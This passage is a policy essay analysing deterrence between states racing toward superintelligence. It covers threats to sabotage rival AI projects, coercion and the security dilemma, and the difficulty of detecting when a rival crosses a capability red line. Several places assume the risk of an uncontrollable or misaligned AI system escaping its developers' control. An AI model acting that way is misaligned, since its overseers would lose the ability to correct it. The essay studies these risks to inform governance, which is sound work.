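Mazarr has since repeated and extended the criticism in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, whose central claim is that superintelligence will emerge unevenly from a thousand incremental steps, with no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack.

In the example, the move to level 3 could be divided into ten steps, each adding about 2% to the risk as the cautious state sees it. The expected loss from any single step would be no more than 2, so the cautious state would never accept a loss of 15 to stop one, even if it were sure to succeed. The bolder state could therefore reach level 3 without ever giving its rival enough reason to act.

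The cautious state can respond in two ways. It can treat the first step as the start of the whole move and weigh the losses from an attack against 20 rather than 2, but its rival may doubt that it would start a war over something so small. Or it can respond to each step with a small intervention. If an intervention meant a loss of 1 and had a 60% chance of preventing a step, it would be worthwhile each time, since it would avert an expected loss of 1.2. This may be the best argument for an escalation ladder, although it requires the cautious state to notice each step.

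A sudden leap would create the opposite problem. Mazarr argues that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. If the bolder state valued that immunity at 20, the value of success would rise from 5 to 25, and D would have to exceed 2.5 instead of 0.5. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. They add that states could set earlier red lines if the recursion proved too fast.

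Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure so that no rival could profit from a first strike, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals might see as a drastic escalation, and to keep their projects visible and vulnerable to each other. In the example, Mazarr's policy lowers s until neither state can impose its threshold on the other. The four premises therefore depend partly on what governments choose to build, and a government that dislikes the resulting veto can try to escape it by protecting its AI infrastructure.

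### A parallel in solar geoengineering

The closest formal parallel comes from climate policy. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, one country cooled the planet against the wishes of the rest. In *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*, Parker, Horton and Keith (2018) asked what would happen if others could cancel the cooling by neutralising the particles or warming the planet by other means. They thought this ability might deter countries from acting alone but might also destabilise international politics.

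Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019), in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, turned the idea into a game. Country A wants more cooling than country B. Each chooses a temperature change g, with cooling as a negative number, and the global change T is the sum of the two. If T_i is the change that country i wants, its total loss is

(b/2)(T_i − T)² + (c/2)g_i².

In the model, each country's losses are the harm from having the wrong temperature plus the cost of its own intervention. If neither country can counteract the other's intervention and they disagree enough about the temperature, A alone sets it. Economists call A the "free-driver". Its position is like that of the bolder state in AI development when nobody threatens it.

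Suppose A wants 4°C of cooling and B wants none, with b = 2 and c = 1. The formulas of Heyen and colleagues then give these losses.

| Outcome | Net cooling | A's loss | B's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cools, B cannot respond | 2.7°C | 5.3 | 7.1 | 12.4 |
| A cools, B warms | 1.6°C | 17.3 | 7.7 | 25.0 |
| Both agree on joint cooling | 1.8°C | 5.3 | 3.6 | 8.9 |
| Both agree on a moratorium | 0°C | 16.0 | 0 | 16.0 |

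Once B can respond, A no longer sets the temperature alone. If they don't cooperate, A cools by 4.8°C and B warms by 3.2°C. The net change falls between their two preferences, and the two countries waste much of their effort. Heyen and colleagues call this a "climate clash". A would rather accept a moratorium, which is what B wants, than face the clash. Both countries would also prefer joint cooling to it. When both treaties are acceptable but the countries rank them differently, Heyen and colleagues assume that the moratorium prevails, because doing nothing is a natural point of agreement.

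The argument about AI requires this mechanism. B gets its way without having to persuade A that cooling is bad, because A wants to avoid the conflict. When Heyen and colleagues fitted their model to estimates of real costs and benefits, the clash occurred over only a narrow range of disagreement. Over most of the remaining range, the prospect of a clash was enough to produce a treaty.

B's power also depends on how much it costs to counteract A's cooling. If warming costs B five times as much per unit as cooling costs A, the net cooling in a clash rises from 1.6°C to about 2.4°C. At a hundred times as much, it is 2.65°C, almost the same as if B could do nothing. At a hundredth as much, A achieves almost no cooling. As counteraction becomes cheaper, the binding line moves from A's preference to B's, just as it moved from level 3 to level 2 when attacks became more likely to succeed.

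The comparison favours the argument in some respects. In the climate model, B's first fraction of a degree costs almost nothing, so B always gains by responding a little, whereas even a small attack on a nuclear-armed rival is costly. Each country in the model also knows exactly what the other wants, so B never has to prove that it objects to the cooling itself and isn't just trying to weaken A.

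### When the most pessimistic estimate rules

The moratorium in the table gives B everything it wants but leaves the two countries worse off in total than when A acted alone, by 16.0 to 12.4. A threat that stops a rival can therefore do harm even if everyone understands the facts. If the facts are uncertain, it can also do harm because the most pessimistic estimate decides for everyone, and that estimate will tend to be too low. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse.

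The error grows with the number of states that have the power to stop a rival's AI project. With the safe limit at 60, the average lowest estimate falls from the earlier 49 with two states to about 37 with five and about 29 with ten. For a project at level 50, which is safe, the chance that at least one state considers it too dangerous rises from about 52% with two states to 84% with five. Few states are likely to have the means to stop a superpower's project, which limits the error, but cheaper sabotage would increase their number.

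Rule by the pessimist may still be better when wrongly advancing would do more harm than wrongly halting. Suppose both states could advance to level 3 together and would share a single risk of catastrophe. If the bolder state is right that the risk is 5%, each state forgoes a net gain of 5 by halting. If the cautious state is right that it is 20%, each avoids a net loss of 10. Halting is then the better choice unless the bolder state is more than two-thirds likely to be right. Giving the two estimates equal weight puts the risk at 12.5%, which is above the 10% at which advancing breaks even.

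The same rule can also block a step that most states would rightly take. A third state might put the risk of level 2 at 20%, while the others put it at 1% and 5%. The average is below 9%, so the step looks worthwhile. But the third state expects to lose 20 from the step, and with s at 0.9 it would attack. The binding line would then fall to level 1 because of one outlying estimate.

Bostrom and colleagues' advice to optimists also applies to pessimists. A cautious state that thought its rival had looked at the evidence honestly would raise its own threshold somewhat.

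The cost of attacking also provides some protection against exaggerated fears. If attacks cost 15 and always succeed, the cautious state leaves alone any project it thinks is less than 15% likely to end in catastrophe, so a modest overestimate does no harm. If attacks cost only 2, it will stop a project it thinks is 3% likely to end in catastrophe, even if the true figure is 1%. As sabotage becomes less costly and more reliable, the threat becomes more credible, but mistaken fears will also more often determine the threshold for both states.

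## The case that the threat is read as containment and speeds the race

The worked example assumed that the cautious state leaves the bolder state alone once the bolder state halts. Halting was therefore worth 0 to the bolder state, which compared that with its small chance of finishing the project under attack. According to the opposing argument, if the bolder state expects the cautious state to exploit a halt, it will count halting as a loss rather than 0, and it may press on even though it takes the threat seriously.

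The suspicion comes from the disagreement itself. The bolder state considers level 3 worth the risk, then learns that a rival government would rather attack than let it take that step. It could conclude that competent people with much the same evidence put the risk four times as high as it does. Or it could conclude that the rival is trying to hold it back, as rivals often do, and is using safety as a pretext. The bolder state sees little danger in choosing the cynical explanation, because if the rival's fear is sincere but exaggerated, ignoring it makes an accident no more likely.

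### A selfish motive in any position

If the cautious state is ahead, its demand looks like an attempt to freeze its lead. A limit of 40 on the earlier scale would let the laggard catch up to 40, but the leader may still have several times as many chips to run AI systems of that level, and the laggard may suspect it of hiding better systems. Requiring both states to halt immediately at their current levels would preserve the lead exactly.

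If the cautious state is behind, say at 30 while the bolder state is at 40, the same limit stops the bolder state and gives the cautious one time to catch up. If the two have equally capable AI, the limit favours whichever is stronger in other ways, since it protects an advantage in wealth or conventional arms that more capable AI might have overturned. Even a ban on a method affects states unequally. Giving up intelligence recursion is a smaller loss for a state with plenty of human researchers than for one that hoped AI would make up for a shortage of them.

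A sincerely frightened state would gain these advantages too, so they don't show that its fear is faked. But the bolder state can nearly always find a selfish motive that would explain the threat, and the cautious state's motives often will be mixed.

### How little the threat reveals

Suppose that the bolder state initially puts 30% on its rival's fear being sincere and 70% on containment. It thinks a sincere state would make the threat with a chance of 0.9. A state seeking containment would make it with a chance of 0.8, because safety is a convenient reason for demanding what it wants anyway. Once the bolder state has heard the threat, its belief in sincerity, h, is

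h = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33.

The threat has raised h, the bolder state's belief that the cautious state is sincere, from 30% to about 33%. Repeating the threat more loudly would achieve little, because a state seeking containment could do the same. For h to reach 50%, the bolder state would have to think that a state seeking containment had at most a 39% chance of making the threat. The cautious state therefore needs a signal that a state seeking containment would be reluctant to copy.

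A threat can even make the bolder state less likely to believe that the cautious state is sincere. The bolder state may think that a frightened government would begin by sharing its evidence and asking for talks. If it puts the chance that a sincere state would make a threat at only 0.5, h falls to 21%. The political scientist Robert Jervis warned of this danger in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that coercion works badly unless a breakdown of cooperation is the worst outcome for the target. Otherwise the target can refuse, and over time it is likely to become convinced that the state threatening it is aggressive.

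### Why halting may look worse than resisting

Now suppose that an insincere rival would follow a halt with further demands, at a cost to the bolder state of F = 10. It might ask for deeper cuts in AI research, or for concessions on trade or territory. Halting is then worth −(1 − h)F instead of 0, and the original halting condition, D > (1 − s)g, becomes

D > (1 − s)g + (1 − h)F.

As before, s is the chance that an attack succeeds, g is the bolder state's expected gain from level 3, and D is the extra damage from an attack. With s at 0.9 and g at 5, the D needed to make the bolder state halt rises from 0.5 to about 7.25. Nearly all of that increase comes from the bolder state's fear of what happens after it halts. If it were 90% sure that its rival was sincere, a D of 1.5 would be enough.

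States most often make compellent threats against much weaker adversaries, and the threats often fail. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) attributes this to the target's concern for its reputation, since a state that gives in once may look easy to push around. A challenger that understood this could make up for the damage to the target's reputation by demanding less or offering a side payment, and the target would then give way. But Sechser argues that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate the damage and offer too little. He illustrates this with the 1939 crisis in which Finland fought the far stronger Soviet Union rather than accept its demands.

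In the example, the cautious state would need to add a side payment of about 6.25 to its threat of damage worth 1. If it believed its rival cared only about losing level 3, it would expect the threat alone to be more than enough. The forbidden step accounts for only 0.5 of the 7.25, so a smaller demand would help mainly by making further demands less likely.

*Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser, 2018) examined more than 200 coercive threats and found that states gave in more readily when they did not expect future challenges. That is discouraging for the United States and China, which are likely to have disputes for decades. But the power gap between them is smaller than the one between the Soviet Union and Finland, so the overconfidence that Sechser attributes to superior strength should be less of a problem.

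### When a stronger threat is less reassuring

The cautious state might try to overcome these doubts by making its threat more frightening, but the political scientist Reid Pauly argues that this can backfire. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) argues that a demand's success depends on a believable assurance as well as a believable threat. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) describes an "assurance dilemma", in which steps that make a threat more believable also make it harder to believe the promise not to punish a rival that complies. For example, a cautious state that shows it can disable its rival's data centres also shows that it could do so after the rival has halted.

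Pauly gives several reasons why a target may expect punishment whatever it does. Most plainly, the demand may be a cover for an attack already planned. Japan, for example, kept sending diplomats to negotiate with the United States in 1941 after deciding on war. A state may also want to look reasonable before using force, and if its rival rejects a demand, it can blame the rival for the violence that follows.

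Even when the threatening state is sincere, meeting one of its demands may bring no relief if it uses the same punishment to enforce others. The United States and China disagree about much besides AI, and a cautious state that cut off chip supplies over AI safety might keep them cut off because of another dispute. Pauly calls such demands entangled and observes that states usually coerce rivals with whom they have many disputes.

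Leaders may also lose control over whether to keep a promise. In 2017 the US Congress limited the president's power to lift certain sanctions on Russia. A government that promised to leave a compliant AI programme alone might similarly have to contend with its legislature, its allies or the winner of the next election.

Complying can lead to further demands. Suppose the bolder state lets in inspectors to prove that it has stopped at level 2, and they find that its systems are closer to level 3 than anyone had thought. The cautious state might then demand more than it had planned to, even though its original promise was honest. Pauly describes targets that defy a demand because they expect an admission to invite further threats.

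In Pauly's nuclear cases, these fears sometimes outweighed credible threats. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's book, describes how South African leaders in the 1980s expected no relief from sanctions if they gave way on nuclear weapons, because foreign governments also wanted an end to apartheid. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein came to see Iraq's choice as sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Pauly studied only four countries, but across them concessions followed more closely when assurances became more credible than when threats did. The exception was Iran, which scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003 under severe threats and without any attempt to reassure it. But it gave up only part of the programme and moved the rest underground or into activities that were easier to deny.

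Pauly also gives a reason to expect less trouble between the United States and China. Threats between equals should be more reassuring than threats from a much stronger state, because each can punish the other for breaking its word. If the ability to punish cut F from 10 to 3 in the example, the damage needed to secure a halt would fall to about 2.5. But the bolder state would have to keep that ability after halting, and today's equality would not reassure it much if it expected future military strength to depend on the AI it was giving up.

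### Speed, secrecy and protection

A state that fears the consequences of halting has more reason to look for ways around the threat. The simplest is to finish before the attack comes, which matters more if, as Mazarr argues, superintelligence would let its owner prevent an attack. Suppose the bolder state could reach level 3 in time by neglecting safety work. If halting were worth 0, it would rush only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was below 10%. If it expects to lose 6.75 by halting, it will rush at any risk below about 17%, so a threat meant to prevent an accident would make one more likely.

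Jervis describes similar reasoning in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was secure enough to survive even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters thought catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first. The more a state fears being at a rival's mercy, the less it can risk waiting for clear evidence of what the rival intends. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies this to AI and calls the result a "suicide region", where both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear their rival's success more.

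The bolder state could also avoid an attack by working in secret. With s at 0.9, the cautious state attacks only if it is at least 83% sure that work on level 3 has begun, so the bolder state only has to hide enough to keep its rival less sure than that. It might have kept its laboratories open if it had trusted its rival, but a suspicious government will worry that inspectors are choosing targets. Secrecy could also make the work more dangerous, since outside experts cannot find mistakes in a project they don't know about.

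The bolder state can also protect its data centres. When halting was worth 0, it would give up as much as 5 in payoff for protection that removed the cautious state's reason to attack. Suspicion lowers the value of halting to −6.75, so the bolder state would now give up as much as 11.75, more than twice the earlier amount.

In an extreme case, suspicion could push the bolder state beyond its own original limit. Without any threat, the binding line would have been at level 3, because the state expected a net loss of 10 from going to level 4. Suppose that it has protected its project and reached level 3 but is still exposed to further demands, and that level 4 would free it from them. If F is more than about 15, avoiding those demands is worth more than 10, so the state goes on to level 4 and the binding line rises.

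### The spiral

Each of these responses gives the cautious state new reasons for alarm. Jervis's broader subject is the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever Britain intended.

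*The Security Dilemma Revisited* summarises Jervis's "spiral model", in which states that want only security can still drive each other into competition and damage their relations. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, defines a spiral more generally as any conflict in which each side's hostile behaviour provokes more from the other. In the AI case, the cautious state threatens sabotage, the bolder state hides and protects its laboratories, and the cautious state, seeing a secretive, fortified project, prepares a larger attack. Pauly points out that coercion worsens the fears behind the security dilemma, because a state making threats really is menacing its rival and wants the rival to know it.

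Jervis thinks spirals are worse when leaders do not understand how frightening they look. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether any country that was not planning aggression had cause to fear the new NATO treaty. Acheson said none had, and cited a biblical saying about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. A government that reasons this way will take its rival's objections as evidence that the rival is planning aggression.

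Hendrycks and Khoja come close to the same inference when they treat a rival's protected project and refusal to negotiate as confirmation of belligerence. A state bidding for domination would behave that way, but so would a state that thought its rival was using AI safety to contain it. The behaviour is therefore weak evidence of which one the cautious state is facing.

The opposite mistake can do just as much damage. Jervis notes that British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. If a cautious state softened its threats to calm a rival it believed was insecure, that rival might in fact want domination and use the extra time to pursue it.

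One remedy for the security dilemma is to make the other side less vulnerable. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles. That reasoning supports Mazarr's advice to disperse and defend AI infrastructure. But Jervis adds that a less vulnerable rival is also harder to coerce and may rely on its protection to commit hostile acts.

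### A model in which both states choose sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Root then adds AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each sharpens competition and reduces stability.

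Illustrative payoffs show how the possibility of a strike could have this effect. Suppose each country gets 3 in a round if neither sabotages the other, and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. In a single round both would sabotage, but over many rounds each can punish sabotage with permanent sabotage. If a country values each round half as much as the one before, cooperating throughout is worth 6 to it and sabotaging first is worth 5, so cooperation can last.

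Now suppose there is a 50% chance after each round that a pre-emptive strike ends the game, with no further payoffs for anyone. Cooperation is then worth 4 and sabotaging first is worth about 4.3. The countries have less reason to cooperate because later rounds may never happen, even though they are no more hostile than before.

Root's results partly support the counterargument, because in the basic game the ability to sabotage leads to sabotage rather than mutual restraint. But in the final version of the model, which adds the accumulating risks of misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation, the two countries can cooperate to limit the technology under some conditions. A bolder state that thinks those risks are small may have much less reason to cooperate, even if its rival greatly fears them.

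### Coercion or self-defence

Hendrycks and Khoja quote Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's complaint that threatening to sabotage a superintelligence project is "unilateral and coercive", and reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and its rivals are only trying to preserve a balance of power. They accept that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expect attitudes to change as security officials come to understand the consequences.

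The reply is persuasive if the bolder state is seeking dominance, but less so if it wants only the economic and military benefits of level 3 and believes the step is safe. Such a state has not announced a bid for dominance, and its rival is threatening to attack it over a technical disagreement. The two sides could also agree on what counts as self-defence and still disagree about whether this project justifies it.

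Whether a threat is justified doesn't determine how its target will respond. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. If governments don't believe that kind of promise, they have little reason to believe assurances that a threat of sabotage is only about safety, or that it will end when they comply.

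Hendrycks and Khoja offer a better defence when they argue that critics blame deterrence for dangers caused by the race. Governments would spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them even if nobody had proposed MAIM. On this view, the bolder state would be suspicious anyway, and clear red lines and inspections would at least give it something definite to comply with. An explicit threat therefore does the most harm where the rivals would otherwise have trusted each other. If they are already racing as fast as they can, the threat can hardly speed them up, although it may still make them more secretive.

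### When defiance pays

Resentment does not by itself make defiance profitable. The figure of 7.25 rests on the assumption that further demands follow a halt and do not follow a failed act of defiance. That could be true if the main concern is reputation, since a state that fights and loses may still persuade its rival not to try again. But if the bolder state fears further demands because it would be too weak to refuse them, a successful attack would leave it at least as weak as a halt. Defiance would then protect it only if the project survived. In that case it halts if

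D > (1 − s)[g + (1 − h)F].

With s at 0.9, the damage needed is only about 1.2. If an insincere rival would make the same demands even after the project succeeded, those demands would give no reason to prefer defiance, and the damage needed would return to 0.5.

| When further demands follow | Damage needed if attacks succeed 90% of the time | Damage needed if attacks succeed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
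| Never | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Only after a halt | 7.25 | 7.75 |
| After a halt or a successful attack | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Whatever happens | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The counterargument is therefore strongest when giving in makes a state look weak in a way that losing a fight does not. Otherwise, its strength depends mostly on how often attacks fail.

Even if the bolder state defies the threat, the binding line may not move. An attack that works 90% of the time will usually keep that state at level 2, however angry it is. Coercion will have failed, but brute force will hold the lower threshold, with harm to both countries. The bolder state could try again, and if each attempt had an independent 10% chance of surviving attack, it would have a better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts. The cautious state would have to keep attacking, and its rival would probably learn from each attack.

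The bolder state also partly controls the success rate. If spending 8 on protection brings that rate below 75%, a government that fears containment will spend it, while one that fears only the loss of level 3 would rather halt. Once the protection is in place, the cautious state has no reason to attack.

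## Whether the cautious state could detect a crossing and stop the project

In the worked example, the cautious state attacks only if it expects more than a 75% chance of success and is fairly sure there is something to attack. A cautious state can't impose its danger threshold on anyone else if it can't see its rival's progress or can't do lasting damage to it.

### Watching a capability from outside

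Unlike a missile site, a level of AI capability has no fixed location, does not take months to build and does not show up in satellite photographs. MIRI applies its seven conditions for deterrence to MAIM and considers the main problem to be the lack of a clear, effective red line that can be monitored.

"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, suggests intelligence recursion, meaning fully automated AI research, as a red line, but MIRI objects that this comes very late. A company that already lets AI write software on its own may be a short step from fully automated research, and its government might turn the results into a decisive weapon before rivals had confirmed that the line had been crossed. It would also be hard to tell when the crossing happened, because each new model speeds up AI researchers a little more than the last.

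The cautious state could instead forbid the abilities that make a recursion possible, but MIRI sees difficulties here too. AI progress is general, so a company that trains a model to program better also makes it better at AI research, even if it didn't intend to. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be, even at a narrow task such as finding software vulnerabilities. A model can also improve considerably after its main training, as developers refine it and connect it to tools that let it work independently, so a system that tested below the line might later cross it without anyone training a new one.

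Developers face these problems even with full access to their own systems. A foreign government has to rely on purchases, power use, stolen documents and the opinions of engineers who may disagree.

Delaney gives some reasons for optimism about detection. China has capable intelligence services, American laboratories probably can't keep their technical work secret from them, and AI has improved steadily enough that a sudden jump would be surprising. But he adds that tracking a technology is much easier than predicting its effects. He also thinks that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might watch the right laboratory and still fail to recognize a crossing. A cautious state already takes the danger seriously, so it may be more prone to the opposite mistake of seeing a crossing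 that hasn't happened.

### False alarms and missed crossings

Jason Ross Arnold describes both kinds of mistake in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was pulling ahead, when it was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a new model design that made each chip far more useful. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had built for considerably less than the cost of comparable American models, partly through better algorithms. Senior American officials said it had surprised them.

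Suppose the cautious state sees a 30% chance that its rival has begun a recursion. It looks for a sign, such as an unexplained surge in chip use, that would appear in 80% of recursions and 20% of ordinary commercial expansions. Seeing the sign raises its estimate to 63%. If its attacks succeed 90% of the time, it needs to be about 83% sure before attacking, so it waits. A second, independent and equally reliable sign raises the estimate to 87%, and it attacks.

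The cautious state waits for both signs, which limits its false alarms to 4% of the cases in which the rival has done nothing, but it misses 36% of actual recursions. If its loss from an attack were 10 instead of 15, it would attack after one sign, missing only 20% of recursions but also attacking in 20% of the cases in which the rival has done nothing.

The bolder state can make a crossing harder to detect by hiding the evidence. If it halved the chance that a recursion would produce each sign, the cautious state would be only 63% sure of a recursion even after seeing both signs, so it would never attack. Arnold expects rivals to conceal their progress and spread disinformation that understates it.

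He also doubts that intelligence agencies could keep up. A breakthrough might happen faster than they could confirm it, and in 2025 the United States alone had at least a dozen laboratories working on the most advanced models, some spread over several sites. Spying can also increase tension, because an agent who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to get there, and the rival can't tell whether the agent was sent to check its progress or to steal its methods.

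Arnold thought China had the easier task because American laboratories had lax security and the United States was an open society. Chinese firms are harder to infiltrate, although many publish their models. If he is right, a cautious China could enforce a line more easily than a cautious United States could.

### Inspections and the secrets they expose

Inspectors could settle many of these doubts. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, since the cautious state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat that is supposed to obtain them. To get inspections, it might have to threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, and MIRI expects states to resist this as blackmail.

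Hendrycks and Khoja think the process could happen in stages. States would begin with the spying and sabotage they can already carry out, and the danger of relying on these would give them a reason to accept inspections. They add that wary rivals would probably reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. A staged process is plausible if the early stages go well, but the cautious state would have the least information to base its threats on during those stages.

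In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why a state might refuse inspectors even if it wanted an agreement. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look almost the same and the technology is used across much of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors therefore need deep access to tell the uses apart, and that access exposes much else because the technology is so widespread.

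Nuclear technology also has civilian and military uses, but they are narrow, so an inspector who visits a power station learns little about the host's tanks and aircraft. An inspector of an advanced AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the state uses it. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that states will prefer to compete in secret, even when both sides would gain from restraint.

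Vaynman and Volpe's argument concerns military use, which matters most to a state that fears domination. A state that fears loss of control has a simpler task. It needs to know how capable a system is but can largely ignore its purpose, because an uncontrollable system is dangerous whether it belongs to an army or an online retailer. Vaynman and Volpe also expect private companies to keep leading AI development and to publicise their breakthroughs, so their work may be fairly visible. But measuring capability precisely would still require the sort of access that Vaynman and Volpe think states will refuse.

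One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on ways to mark military AI, such as distinct hardware. These markings could show which systems belonged to the armed forces, but not how close a commercial laboratory was to the cautious state's danger threshold.

### How low to draw the line

A lower line gives the cautious state more time after a crossing. Suppose it needs six months to notice a crossing, check the evidence and prepare a response. If the line is at recursion and superintelligence follows in three months, the response comes three months too late. If superintelligence takes a year, the state has six months to spare. Moving the line to an ability that the bolder state will reach two years before recursion adds two years in either case, which leaves time for slow intelligence work and perhaps a second attempt at sabotage.

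A low line covers ordinary commercial AI, so the cautious state has more projects to watch. Suppose it has a 5% chance of missing any one project that crosses the line. If three projects cross, the chance of missing at least one is 14%. If thirty do, it is 79%. The number of projects able to cross a fixed line will also tend to grow as developers find cheaper methods, as DeepSeek did. Missing a project matters less when the line is far below the real danger, but a rival that has crossed several times without being stopped may no longer be deterred by the threat.

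In her chapter in the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period of ambiguity before advanced AI arrives, when states can easily misjudge each other, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. If she is right, a low line has another drawback, because it would lengthen the period in which the cautious state had to decide whether each new product was a violation. Miles Brundage, in the next chapter, considers speed itself dangerous because it encourages developers to neglect safety.

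MIRI proposes drawing lines at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which would avoid having to measure capability. Chip factories and large data centres are easier to find and disable than an AI capability. The aim is to prevent advanced AI from being developed, and MIRI accepts that this would delay some of the technology's benefits.

The bolder state would be harder to deter under this proposal because it would have to give up more. Suppose it would lose 20 from a limit on computing power, compared with 5 from forgoing level 3. If attacks succeed 90% of the time and halting brings no further demands, the extra damage needed to make it comply rises from 0.5 to 2. That is still modest, because the targets are large and stationary, which keeps the success rate high.

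A more serious problem is that capability can rise under a fixed limit on computing power. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given result every year, after three years the same chips could do what once took eight times as many. The cautious state would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability at 40, and a bolder state that suspected containment would see each reduction as the further demand it had feared. MIRI's proposal makes violations easier to detect, but it probably also gives the bolder state more reason to doubt the cautious state's motive.

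### Whether sabotage ends a project or delays it

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can already sabotage the most advanced AI projects. The hardware costs billions of dollars and fills data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough for powerful states to block them for months or years. Protecting all of this would take a lot of time and effort.

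The critics accept much of this description but expect the target to recover. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere, and might eventually spread the work over many sites or protect it underground. MIRI adds that developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. An attack on the hardware would have to reach many types of machine under different operators, who could switch them off once they noticed the attack. Even Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached.

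The cautious state also cannot rehearse an attack on a whole country's AI industry. James Fearon makes a similar point about a disarming nuclear strike in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He thinks no state could attempt one with much confidence, because it is so complex and nobody can test it under real conditions. A failed attack on data centres would be far less disastrous for the attacker than a failed nuclear strike, but the cautious state may still have little idea whether its chance of success is 60% or 90%.

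The two sides are closer than they first appear, because both judge MAIM by the delay it achieves. Hendrycks and Khoja say it is meant to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. Delaney gives about a 25% chance that the threats and attacks will slow AI development by at least six months. He multiplies a 70% chance that Beijing sees the threat, a 60% chance that China then takes effective action, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down.

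How much a delay is worth depends on what happens during it. Suppose that each year brings a 20% chance of something that removes the danger of level 3 for good, such as a treaty or a reliable way to control the AI. The cautious state expects to lose 20 if its rival reaches level 3, so a delay of T years saves it

20 × (1 − 0.8^T).

An attack that causes a loss of 15 is worthwhile only if it delays the project by more than six years, while a loss of 1 is justified by a delay of about three months. An attack with the smaller loss that reliably delayed the project by six months would save about 2.1 each time, and ten in succession would give a 67% chance of a permanent solution within five years. Sabotage can therefore enforce the threshold without ending the project, provided that each attack causes little loss and the target doesn't learn to prevent it.

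But the prospect of a single delay would do little to deter the bolder state. If finishing a year late cut the value of level 3 from 5 to 4.5, it would take 4.5 of extra damage to make that state halt, compared with 0.5 when attacks succeed 90% of the time.

Delaying the bolder state's project does more to prevent domination than to prevent loss of control. If the bolder state leads by six months, a seven-month setback lets a rival that is still racing overtake it. A cautious state that has stopped at 40 gains no such advantage, and the delayed system will be just as dangerous unless someone has used the time to make it safer.

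A state that fears domination may also need a different kind of sabotage from one that fears loss of control. Delaney notes that an attacker could claim to have tampered with a rival's AI, which might make the rival reluctant to trust it with military work. That would suit a state that feared domination. A state that feared loss of control could be making a mistake if it actually tampered with the AI, because this might make the system less predictable to the people responsible for it.

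### How the bolder state can protect itself

In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND describes three strategies for averting attacks on AI projects: "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward".

The bolder state can protect its project by hiding facilities, strengthening them, intercepting attacks and keeping spare capacity, perhaps in allied countries. Spare capacity could be very effective in the worked example. Suppose the bolder state runs its project at three independent sites, any one of which could finish the work, and each attack on a site succeeds 90% of the time. The chance of stopping all three is about 73%, just below the 75% that makes an attack worthwhile. Dividing the project between three sites would make it easier to stop if all three had to keep working, because the attacker would need to disable only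 one.

Mueller identifies two weaknesses in this strategy. The state pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever it has left unprotected. Protection also deters only if attacking is expensive. In the example, an attack that costs 1 is worth trying whenever it has more than a 5% chance of success, so a well-protected state might be safe from missiles and still suffer constant minor sabotage. The "preempt" part of the strategy, disabling the other side's means of attack before it can use them, could start the war both states want to avoid.

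A state that can't protect everything may threaten to retaliate. Mueller thinks this would work best against large attacks, which are easy to trace and could lead to war. Small attacks are easier to deny, though they probably do less harm. Threatening only the attacker's AI project may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might accept damage to both sides' projects. A cautious state that has already stopped at 40 would have even less to lose. Fear of wider retaliation might still make it unwilling to attack, even if it were able to.

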